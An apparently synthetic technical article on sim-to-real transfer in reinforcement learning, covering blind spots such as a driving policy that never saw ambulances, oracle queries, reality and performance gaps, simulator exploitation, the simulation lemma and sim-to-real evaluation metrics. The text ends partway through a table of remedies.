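# Sim-to-real failures in reinforcement learning and asking an oracle for help during execution

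## Training in simulation, acting in the world and asking for help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In robotics and automated driving, much of this learning happens in a simulator, a program that computes what a machine would sense and what its movements would cause. Engineers then load the learned behaviour onto a physical machine. This step, known as sim-to-real transfer, often goes wrong because every simulator omits or misrepresents something. Engineers can remove some of the resulting failures before deployment, but they do not foresee others. To handle those, the machine may need a way to ask a person or a better-informed system for help while it is acting.

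### A car that has never met an ambulance

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to steer, turn and stop in a driving simulator with no ambulances or fire trucks. On a real road with an ambulance nearby, the trained car confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. The group's longer paper, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), adds that the car cannot tell an ambulance from a big white car.

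In the driving example, the *agent* is the program that drives, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. The environment's *state* at each moment includes where every vehicle is, how fast it is moving, how wet the road is, and whether the white vehicle behind is carrying a patient. The agent receives an *observation*, the processed output of its sensors, which may contain much less information than the state. It then takes an *action*, such as braking or holding its speed, and receives a *reward*, a number that the designers assign to outcomes (for example, a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a collision). The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions.

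Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for setting it below 1. This keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A car that decides ten times a second with γ at 0.95 has an effective horizon of about two seconds, which is rather short for responding to an ambulance.

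### What the simulator's state leaves out

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In words: the agent sees the full state, and the state together with the action settles the probabilities of what happens next, so that earlier history adds nothing. In symbols, an MDP is a tuple (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, γ). Here *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward. The best policy π is the one with the highest expected return,

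$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over everything that chance decides.

Real machines rarely see the full state. The *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, therefore adds a set *Z* of possible observations and a function *O*(*z* | *s*), the probability of observing *z* when the true state is *s*. An agent in a POMDP can use its memory of past observations and actions to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, even with a perfect model of the world, computing that belief and the best policy for it generally takes far too much computation to be feasible, so practical systems use approximations.

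Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) model the simulator as an MDP and the real world as a POMDP. The same agent operates in both and represents its surroundings in the same way. This representation captures everything in the simulator but only part of what matters in the real world, where several different states can look identical to the agent. This is called *perceptual aliasing*. For example, a robot in a building may see a door that could be any of several doors, each requiring a different turn.

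A real car's camera picks up an ambulance's flashing lights, but this helps only if the agent's internal description of the scene distinguishes an ambulance from other vehicles. Training in a simulator without ambulances does not teach the agent to make that distinction, and more hours in the same simulator do not help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2018 that an agent that cannot tell two such situations apart cannot learn to act optimally in both, however much simulated experience it has.

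Suppose a car makes 100,000 decisions and earns one point for each sensible one. In 1,000 of them a large white vehicle is coming up behind, and one of those vehicles is an ambulance. Pulling over unnecessarily loses the point, and blocking the ambulance loses 500 points. If the car always drives on, it loses 500 points; if it pulls over for every large white vehicle, it loses 999. Driving on is the best fixed response to this observation, but it always blocks the ambulance. Retraining the policy on real roads would not change that as long as the observation stays the same. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an observation a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states behind it.

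### Why robots practise in simulation at all

Training in simulation is useful despite these risks because learning by trial and error takes many errors. A robot hand has to experience many slips to learn to recover when an object begins to slip, and a legged robot has to fall to learn to get up. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a simulator can stage the slip 1,000 times and that a simulated fall breaks nothing. A simulator can also restore a saved state exactly and replay it with a different action or friction coefficient, which is impossible with a physical robot.

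Simulation is also fast. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. Developers report speedups of 100 to 1,000 times over older arrangements from running both the physics and the learning on one graphics processor. *Physical AI* cites Rudin and colleagues (2022), who trained walking policies for four-legged robots in minutes. Training in simulation has also produced striking results in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, includes the example of quadrotor drones that outperformed human champions in racing.

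Every episode on physical hardware takes robot time and usually human time, which is another reason to train in simulation. But the agent then gains experience only of the simulator's world. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that simulated data tend to be clean and well structured, and often lack the noise, variability and rare events of real data, such as an encounter with an ambulance.

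### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities that discussions of sim-to-real transfer often conflate. One is the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. For the dynamics, they define it as the average difference between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the real outcome, taken over the states and actions that occur in the real system. They define the gap in observations similarly, by comparing simulated and real sensor readings in the same state. Sources of these differences include friction, motor delay, camera noise and missing objects.

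The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy. It is the absolute difference between the return that the policy can expect in simulation and the return it can expect in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. Suppose the simulated brakes are slightly stronger than the real ones. A car that keeps measuring its distance to the vehicle ahead will use this feedback to correct for the error, braking for longer and stopping in nearly the same place. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, and that the policy only has to be robust to the remaining differences.

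According to the monograph *Physical AI*, policies for legged robots trained entirely in simulation, with varied dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely transfer to real robots without further training. Object manipulation is harder, and transfer typically requires some real data. The monograph also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2025) that counts against making fidelity the only aim. Policies trained in a single faithful replica of a real scene succeeded in that scene 25 percent of the time. Policies trained across looser variants, which preserved the objects and their uses but changed the details, succeeded 90 percent of the time. One plausible explanation is that a single replica lets a policy depend on details that differ slightly from the real scene.

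A tiny reality gap can also hide a serious failure. The ambulance simulator may be right about nearly everything a car meets in a year. In the invented example above, without discounting, the policy earns 100,000 points in simulation and 99,500 on the road, a performance gap of half a percent. Expected return is an average, so the one serious failure barely changes it unless the designers attach a very large penalty to that failure. A car that never leaves its parking space also has no performance gap, because it scores equally badly in simulation and on the road. A small gap is therefore good news only alongside a high return on the real system.

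### The oracle and the price of asking

An agent that cannot tell an ambulance from a van may be able to get help from an *oracle*, a person or system that it can ask during execution what to do. Despite the name, real oracles can be wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an oracle as something that can judge whether a given action is acceptable in the true state and that has its own policy for the real world. Their basic formulation assumes that this policy is optimal. The oracle could be a second machine with different sensors. For example, an agent with an ordinary camera, which captures colour but not three-dimensional shape, could ask a machine with a lidar (a laser scanner), which captures shape but not colour.

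A *query* is a request to the oracle during execution, and the kind of help the oracle gives varies. In the experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which use modified video games in place of the real world, the agent asks for the best action, carries it out and then returns to its own policy. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the oracle takes over the controls instead. The agent, called the "novice", trains on tasks that it masters alone, and the oracle, called the "expert", becomes available only later, on unfamiliar tasks. At every step, a rule μ, called a *query policy*, selects which of the two acts, based on the current state and the novice's internal computations. The same rule therefore determines when the expert takes over and when the novice resumes control.

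Asking for help can take a person's attention, cause a delay or incur a fee for a larger model. Danesh and colleagues represent this as a penalty on the same scale as the reward. They run the expert alone on the test tasks and divide its average return per episode by the average episode length, which gives a typical reward per action. Each step the expert takes for the agent then incurs a penalty equal to a fraction α of that amount, with α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, an agent that hands over every step earns about zero, because the penalties cancel out the expert's return.

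Other query policies can be compared with two extremes. An agent that *never asks* incurs no query penalties but makes all the mistakes of its own policy. An agent that *always asks* avoids those mistakes if the oracle is reliable, but incurs a penalty at every step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use both as baselines, describing the first as insufficiently cautious and the second as overly conservative.

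In the running example, suppose the oracle is infallible and each query subtracts a tenth of a point. The car that never asks ends with 99,500 points. The car that always asks treats the ambulance correctly but loses 10,000 points to queries and ends with only 90,000. A car that asks only when a large white vehicle approaches loses 100 points and ends with 99,900. It still asks about 999 ordinary vehicles, because the query policy receives the same limited observation as the driving policy and can't distinguish them from the ambulance. The car can't rely on asking whenever the driving policy is unsure, either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress that the agent is confident when it makes errors of this type, so its uncertainty estimates are misleading where it needs help. The car therefore needs some other signal that it should ask about large white vehicles.

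### Where one can intervene

Asking an oracle is one of several remedies, which apply at different times. Before training, engineers can improve the simulator by measuring the real machine's friction and delays and adding objects they know are missing. They can also change the training, for instance through *domain randomization*, which exposes the policy to many variants of the simulator so that it tolerates differences from reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call the first approach reducing the reality gap and the second overcoming it. During execution, the agent can slow down when a monitor signals trouble, or query the oracle. Afterwards, engineers can use the record of failures and answers to correct the simulator and retrain the policy. In the ambulance example, the earliest remedy is also the simplest. If engineers notice that the simulator has no ambulances, they can add them, with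 a reward for pulling over, so that the policy can learn to tell the two cases apart.

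## Why policies that work in simulation fail on physical systems

Ambulances missing from a driving simulator are easy to add once someone notices, but most mismatches are harder to spot, and different ones can look alike on hardware. A robot arm that overshoots its target may be carrying a heavier object than the simulated one, receiving commands late, or running on a worn gearbox. Each fault needs a different repair, so engineers must first identify the fault. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. *Physical AI* adds situations missing from training and a faulty test of success, which are easier to overlook.

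### Bodies, contact and time steps

Most robot simulators compute dynamics, the way forces produce motion, for perfectly rigid bodies with ideal joints, but real links bend and vibrate under load and real gears have some free play. Simulators simplify contact between bodies even further to save computing time, for instance by reducing the touching surfaces to a few points. Errors in simulated contact typically show up on hardware as grasps that slip or parts that jam.

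*PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, ran 40 real trials of each task and found that unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure in every task. The paper attributes the slipping to the cardboard object, which the simulator treated as rigid. Real cardboard compresses and its edges round off, which lowers the effective friction and changes the direction in which the surface pushes back. As a result, grips that held in simulation gave way, especially during fast movements.

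A simulator with sound physics still gives wrong results if parameters such as mass are wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared matched pairs of simulated and real attempts. Across all policies, 57 pairs succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model, put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot pushed it out of place more easily. Weighing the bin would have revealed the error, but friction and stiffness are harder to measure.

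Some of these numbers also change during use. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A robot that jumps well on a full battery may fall short an hour later. Wear loosens joints over months, and heat changes how motors and sensors behave. Engineers can see these effects by repeating one fixed manoeuvre on a full battery, on a nearly empty one, and again after weeks of use.

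Simulators also introduce numerical errors because they advance time in small steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, treats the current speed and acceleration as constant until the next step. If a frictionless spring oscillates at 10 radians per second and each step lasts a hundredth of a second, this method adds 1 percent to the spring's energy at every step. After one simulated second, the swing is 64 percent wider, when it should not have changed. Robot simulators use more stable methods, but some error remains and can build up over a long task. Engineers test for this error by rerunning the same motion with a smaller time step and checking whether the outcome changes.

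Such errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines a benchmark task in which a robot places a can in a basket. One policy succeeded in 74.4 percent of attempts with the benchmark's 10-gram can and in 95.6 percent with a 100-gram can. With the 10-gram can and the contact solver set to 32 iterations per step, it succeeded in 86.7 percent. The policy was the same throughout, so a good part of its apparent failure rate came from the simulated contact.

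### Motors and delays

A policy for a robot arm usually outputs a target, such as a joint angle, and a chain of electronics turns that target into motion. Many simulators apply the required torque to the joint instantly. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) notes that this omits the motor's own inertia and damping, friction that varies with speed, and cogging, which is the uneven magnetic pull inside a motor. Manufacturers also build filters and current limits into the motor electronics, often without giving customers access to them.

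Delay makes movements jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed. It causes instability because the policy acts on old information. The policy corrects an error, observes the same error before the correction has taken effect, and corrects it again. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves another 1.4 metres if its brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones. Recording the time at each stage, from the camera image to the motor's response, shows where the delay arises.

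### Replaying identical commands

The standard way to diagnose errors in simulated dynamics and actuation is to replay a real robot's commands in simulation. Engineers record the robot's commands and resulting motion. They then start the simulated robot in the same state, give it the same commands and compare the two motions step by step.

The replay sends the same fixed commands to both robots instead of running the policy. A running policy would react to the first small difference, the two robots would soon receive different commands, and the original error would be hard to separate from its consequences. With fixed commands, the way the movements differ helps identify the cause. If a simulated joint makes the right movement 20 milliseconds too early, the simulator is probably missing a delay. If the joint responds to commands too weak to move the real one, the simulator is probably missing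 friction.

Testing joints separately narrows the search for the cause of a mismatch between simulation and hardware. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) sent square and sine waves of torque to one motor at a time while the other joints held still. It also sent random noise to all the joints together. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) compared hardware recordings with several versions of its simulator. Adding measured joint friction and latency brought the simulated positions and velocities much closer to the real ones. Differences in torque remained, even after adding a neural network trained to predict it, so a simulator can reproduce how a robot moves and still get the forces wrong.

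The comparison also fails if the real and simulated robots start in different states, which is hard to avoid when they touch the ground. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In their simulator, a standing robot's feet sink slightly into the floor, and the depth determines how hard the floor pushes back. Raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres halves that force, and tilting it by 2 degrees changes the supporting moment by about 45 percent. A replay that starts 2 millimetres too high therefore shows a large discrepancy that is not caused by the motors.

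Fey and colleagues used the robot's joint and motion sensors to estimate the foot position that would reproduce the real forces, then replayed stretches of about half a second. They trained a network to correct only the commands sent to the simulated joints. On running data not used in training, the corrections cut the error in total torque by 69.2 percent. This suggests that much of the original error came from the motor model.

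A replay tests only the motions in the recording, and real motion is never exactly repeatable. Turbulent air, for example, pushes a drone differently on each flight. Engineers can run the same commands several times on the real machine to measure how much the runs differ. A simulator can't be expected to match any single run more closely than that.

### Sensors

When perception fails, a robot often appears to carry out a good plan in the wrong place. Simulated depth cameras typically return clean distances, while real ones lose readings on shiny surfaces and at the edges of objects. Real lidar returns vary with the surface's material and angle. Simplified camera models leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by recording an image line by line.

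Simulators often represent sensor error as independent random noise of constant size. Real errors tend to persist from one reading to the next and to change with motion, temperature and lighting. Averaging ten readings reduces independent errors of about 1 centimetre to roughly 3 millimetres, but it doesn't reduce an error that is the same in all ten. A policy that learned to combine successive readings in simulation may therefore act on much worse position estimates on a physical system than it did in training.

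Engineers can check a simulation against the real machine by placing both in matching states and comparing their sensor readings. Establishing the cause after a failure is harder. *Play2Perfect* (2026) reports 18 failures in 60 real trials of assembly tasks. The researchers could easily identify the failures in which the tracking system lost the object completely, but they could not reliably tell whether smaller tracking errors had contributed to the rest.

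### Software, safety stops and people

The way engineers put a system together can introduce further differences. Messages between real components can arrive late or not at all, and some robots slow to a halt when message loss persists. A safety system may stop an arm from crossing a virtual wall that did not exist in training. In the policy's observations, this can resemble a motor that has stopped responding. Engineers can check for such problems by delaying messages and triggering safety stops in the simulator, using the same control software as on the robot.

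Training in simulation may also depend on measurements and starting conditions that are unavailable on the real system. The reward may use exact collision data, and each attempt may begin with objects at precise positions and speeds that no one could arrange in a laboratory. The real robot then encounters different situations, and its engineers may be unable to compute the reward they used in simulation.

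People are especially hard to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow fixed movement patterns with a few basic reactions to the robot. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot can learn to drive straight at them, and on a real pavement it will come too close to people who do not move. Replaying recorded human movements is only a partial test, because the recorded person can't react to what the new policy does. Supervised trials can show how real people respond.

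### Missing situations and false successes

Some policies fail even though the simulator is accurate in every situation it contains, as in the ambulance example. These failures cluster around unfamiliar objects, layouts or starting positions, and overall success rates can conceal them. If a robot always succeeds with familiar objects but succeeds only 40 percent of the time with an unfamiliar type that makes up 5 percent of its work, its overall success rate is still 97 percent. Reporting results separately for each condition reveals the problem, but only if someone thought to test that condition.

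A simulator may also count an attempt as a success when the result would be useless in practice. *Physical AI* gives the example of a part inserted to the right depth that would not hold in a real fixture. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a policy that had to place a can beside a pot. In some scenes, the policy used the wrong arm and struck the pot. The simulated collision pushed the pot unrealistically far, which left it beside the can, so the attempt passed the success test. The real pot moved much less, and such attempts often failed. On hardware, the three training methods compared in the paper achieved between 2 and 6 clean successes in 25 trials, meaning that the policy moved the can without shoving the pot. Someone has to watch the physical outcome to audit a success test, because the recorded score contains the same mistake.

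Similar gaps appear in systems with no physical body. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the analysis to software agents, in which a large language model works by calling other programs. An observation gap arises when users make typing errors or write in languages rare in training, and an action gap arises when the available tools include confusing near-duplicates. A transition gap arises when real tools time out or return partial data, and a reward gap arises because tools take time and money, which a score based only on accuracy ignores. In one study they cite, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5 percent with English instructions to 28.5 percent with Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 5.5 to 46.5 percent. The models often chose the right tool but filled in values in the user's language, which the tool did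 not accept. These figures are evidence for the observation gap, but the paper has no comparable measurements for the other three.

### How training finds the simulator's errors

A mismatch may be harmless until training selects behaviours that score higher because of it. Reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and favours those with the highest simulated return. That return is the real return plus the simulator's error, so training favours behaviours whose return the simulator overestimates. Researchers call this *exploitation* of the simulator. Suppose 1,000 behaviours would each score 50 points in reality, and the simulator adds a random error to each score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking behaviour will score about 66 in simulation but still score 50 on the robot.

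In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train nine policies to reach a given point indoors in a simulator called Habitat. They then ran each policy 45 times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room with cardboard obstacles, and 45 times in a scanned copy of that room in Habitat. In Habitat, an agent that drove into a wall slid along it, and some policies learned to use this to cut corners. Habitat also measured the distance travelled during each slide as a straight line from start to end, so the agent got credit for a path that passed through the wall. The real robot could not slide this way because its bump sensors stopped it on contact.

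Nearly all the policies had simulated success rates close to 100 percent, but their real success rates varied widely. One policy, which used an ordinary camera and had trained with sliding enabled, scored 0.80 in simulation and 0.61 on the robot, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards reaching the goal by a short path. When the researchers disabled sliding in the simulated test, its score fell to 0.64, close to the real result. Across all nine policies, the same change raised the correlation between simulated and real success rates from 0.18 to 0.844. The 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the simulator's settings using the same nine policies. According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), several other navigation simulators also enabled sliding by default, a convention from video games, where it makes human control smoother.

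Further training in simulation can turn a tolerable mismatch with the real robot into a failure. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey and colleagues first trained a humanoid jumping policy to imitate a reference motion, in a simulator without the motor correction, and it worked on the real robot. They then continued training in the same simulator with a reward for jumping higher. The new policy failed on landing, while a policy given the same extra training in the corrected simulator landed stably. Fey and colleagues consider this failure consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the motor model. Their uncorrected running policy also failed at a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, triggering the robot's protection against overheating motors after a few seconds. The corrected policy reached 3.13 metres per second.

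Simulators learned from data have a similar weakness. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural networks trained on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to predict its next state. The networks had no falls to learn from, because none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained one. Policies trained in the simplest of these simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes simulated by the networks, but in all 80 test episodes run outside them. These policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' policy.

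*Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful attempts with a smaller time step, stricter solver settings or slightly different contact parameters, and discarding behaviours that no longer succeed. This catches behaviours that depend on numerical artefacts. It would not have caught the sliding robots, because sliding was a deliberate rule of the simulator and would still have worked with a smaller time step.

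### How small errors compound

In a closed loop, each action changes what the policy sees next. If a walking robot's foot lands slightly off target, the robot ends up in a slightly unfamiliar posture, and its next step may be worse. Feedback often corrects such errors, as with the car that brakes for longer when its brakes are weak. But the policy has to make the correction from the state the error produced, and it may never have trained in that state.

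The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002), limits how much damage this can do. Suppose a policy has rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, and the simulator gets the rewards right but the next-state probabilities slightly wrong. In every state, these probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. If ε is 0.01, the simulator misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability at each step.

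Let *V*(*s*) be the value of state *s*, meaning the return that the policy can expect from there. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V_{\text{sim}}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s)\, V_{\text{sim}}(s')$$

Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ under the policy. The same equation holds for the real system, with *P*<sub>real</sub> and *V*<sub>real</sub>. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives two terms:

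$$V_{\text{sim}}(s) - V_{\text{real}}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s) - P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s)\big] V_{\text{sim}}(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s) \big[V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{real}}(s')\big]$$

The first term is the cost of a wrong prediction at this step. No state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning a reward of 1 forever. Moving a share ε of the probability from the worst state to the best therefore changes the result by at most γε/(1 − γ). The second term carries forward the error at the next state. If Δ is the largest value error in any state, this term is at most γΔ. So

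$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the highest possible return is 100. The guarantee is therefore almost useless, even though the simulator is 99 percent right at every step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is far more useful, at 0.9 out of a possible 10. The bound's usefulness depends on the size of the error relative to the length of the task. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percent of the maximum return at γ = 0.99, the simulator could misplace only about one part in 2,000 of the probability at each step.

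The bound is loose because its derivation charges the full error at every step, even after the simulated and real futures have already separated. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two futures still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

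For the same numbers this gives a bound of 49.7, and no smaller one can hold in general. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state system, which can be pictured as a walking robot. In the simulator, the robot stays upright forever and earns 1 point per step, for a return of 100. In reality, it has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step and never gets up after a fall, for a return of about 50.3. The return drops by about half because the simulator makes the same harmful 1 percent error at every step and the robot can't recover from a fall.

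Most tasks allow some recovery, so these figures are worst cases. Total variation can also treat a small error in physical motion as a complete mismatch. If the simulator predicts that a foot will land at exactly 10.0 centimetres and it always lands at exactly 10.1, the two distributions don't overlap and ε is 1, even if the robot walks well.

The survey also gives a version of the lemma for simulators learned from data. This version replaces the worst-case error with the average error on the recorded data, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. That term was large for the ANYmal policies, which had moved far outside the recorded data, although the simulators they were trained in predicted that data accurately.

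### When danger looks like an ordinary situation

Exploitation of simulator flaws and compounding errors are often visible in the robot's motion, but perceptual aliasing, in which different real situations produce the same observation, may not be visible until it is too late to prevent a failure.

*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground. The robot may receive the same description of its state on both surfaces, but the same step leads to different results because the friction differs. That description is the full state in a simulator with only dry ground, but it becomes a partial observation once snow is possible. Adding a variable for the surface would make it a full state again.

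A policy with memory can sometimes infer the missing variable. After one or two small slips, the robot's recent observations and commands contain evidence that the floor is slippery, and a policy trained on many surfaces can use it to shorten its steps. Memory doesn't help the car that sees the ambulance behind it as a white van, because its history is the same as it would be with any other van until the ambulance fails to get past.

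A driving policy trained in a simulator without ambulances confidently keeps driving when it encounters one on the road, because doing so always earned a good reward in simulation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train separate *blind-spot models* on real-world feedback to predict where the policy's choice will be unacceptable.

### What the agent could notice for itself

A monitor that receives only the agent's observations can detect a mismatch only if the mismatch changes those observations. The table groups the mismatches by whether they do.

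| Mismatch | Could the agent's own observations reveal it? | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Motor delay, wrong mass, joint friction | Yes, within a few steps, because the measured motion departs from the commanded motion | A policy with memory can adapt, and a monitor can raise an alarm |
| Slippery floor, soft or slipping object | Only after contact, sometimes too late to recover | Cautious first contact, then adaptation or a query |
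| Falling battery voltage, heat, wear | Yes, if the agent measures them or keeps a long enough record of its motion | Gradual adaptation, maintenance, a lower speed |
| Glare, missing depth readings, unfamiliar-looking objects | Often, because the readings differ from those in training | An alarm or a query before acting |
| Lost messages, safety stops | Yes, if the policy receives the status signal; otherwise they resemble a faulty motor | A planned fallback |
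| People who behave unlike the simulated ones | Partly, once they depart from the expected movement | Keeping a distance, slowing down, a query |
| A simulator error that the policy exploits | Not during training; on hardware, when the expected motion fails to occur | Checks before deployment, an alarm afterwards |
| Aliased situations, such as an ambulance that appears as a van | No, if the agent's history is the same too | Other sensors, or an oracle that can see the difference |
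| A success test that accepts bad outcomes | No, if the agent judges success by the same test | Someone else's inspection of the result |

System identification (measuring the real machine's parameters) and domain randomization can help with many of the failures in the upper rows before deployment. In the last two rows, a more sensitive monitor on the same observations will not help, because those observations contain no difference to detect. The instruction to ask about large white vehicles has to come from someone who knows that some of them are ambulances, or from a record of earlier mistakes.

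## Measuring the gap and shrinking it before deployment

Engineers who suspect that a simulator omits a motor delay or uses the wrong friction value still need to find out how much the error matters and whether a fix worked. They can compare simulated and real motion, compare success rates in simulation and on the robot, or check whether both rank a set of policies in the same order. Any of these measures can look good even when a policy fails on the robot.

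### Replay error, success rates and rankings

Replaying a real robot's commands in simulation yields the *replay error*. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the mean squared distance between the simulated and the real state over the *T* steps of a recording:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2$$

This measure needs only an existing log, so engineers can compute it before they risk running a new policy on the robot. But it covers only the situations in the log. It also gives a 2-centimetre error in a foot's height the same weight at landing as in mid-swing, where the error is usually harmless.

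A lower replay error does not always lead to a better policy. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid policies in one simulator and used another as a stand-in for reality. They corrected the first simulator in several ways and replayed one-second stretches of motion to measure the remaining error. Fitting the simulator's physical parameters left an average joint position error of 41.5 millimetres, while using a neural network to correct its predicted states left 21.5 millimetres. They then fine-tuned policies in each corrected simulator. On the hardest motions, policies from the parameter-fitted simulator succeeded every time, while those from the network-corrected one succeeded 66.7 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the network's weakness to overfitting, with errors that grew during the motion.

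Comparing a policy's success rates in simulation and on hardware comes closer to what an operator wants to know. But it doesn't show why a policy fails, or how badly. Of two policies with equal success rates, one may drop an object back on the table while the other crushes it. Small samples also make the rates uncertain. With six successes in ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 31 to 83 percent.

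The success rate in simulation alone can fail to predict failure on the real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without any simulator randomization survived 95 percent of its simulated runs, compared with 91 and 94 percent for two policies trained with randomization. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

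*Physical AI* describes SureSim, a method that uses a small number of matched simulated and real trials to estimate the simulator's bias, then corrects the results of a much larger batch of simulated trials. If the real robot succeeds 10 percentage points less often than the simulated one in the matched trials, and the large batch has a success rate of 80 percent, SureSim estimates a 70 percent success rate for the real robot, with a confidence interval around it. SureSim needed a modest 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials than hardware-only testing to reach an interval of similar width.

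Developers often want to know only which of several policies is best. For this they can use the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which Kadian and colleagues introduced in the navigation study that exposed the sliding robots. If policy *i* scores *x*<sub>i</sub> in simulation and *y*<sub>i</sub> on the robot, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all policies, the coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

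A correlation near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also do better on the robot, and one near 0 means that simulated scores don't predict which policies will do better. The coefficient ignores the overall level of the scores, so policies that score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation and 30, 20 and 10 in reality have a correlation of exactly 1. It also depends on which policies are included. Adding one policy that fails both in simulation and on the robot can raise it considerably.

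A simulator can rank policies correctly even when none of them works well on a real robot. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five policies on simulated data alone and tested each on a real arm, with ten trials on each of four tasks. The policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, but the best succeeded in only 25 percent of its trials and the worst in none.

Correlation also treats a harmless swap between two nearly equal policies much like a harmful one. The *mean maximum rank violation* instead weighs each error by its size. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the simulator misorders relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. By both measures, trials in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot workspaces, predicted real results far better than the usual offline test, which measures how closely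 a policy's actions match those in held-out recordings.

### Choosing a remedy

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend that engineers first reduce the reality gap as much as they can and then train the policy to cope with the rest. The main remedies differ in what they change and what data they require.

| Remedy | What changes | Data needed | Mismatch addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | The simulator's parameters | Measurements or recorded motions that exercise each parameter | Wrong mass, friction, gain or delay |
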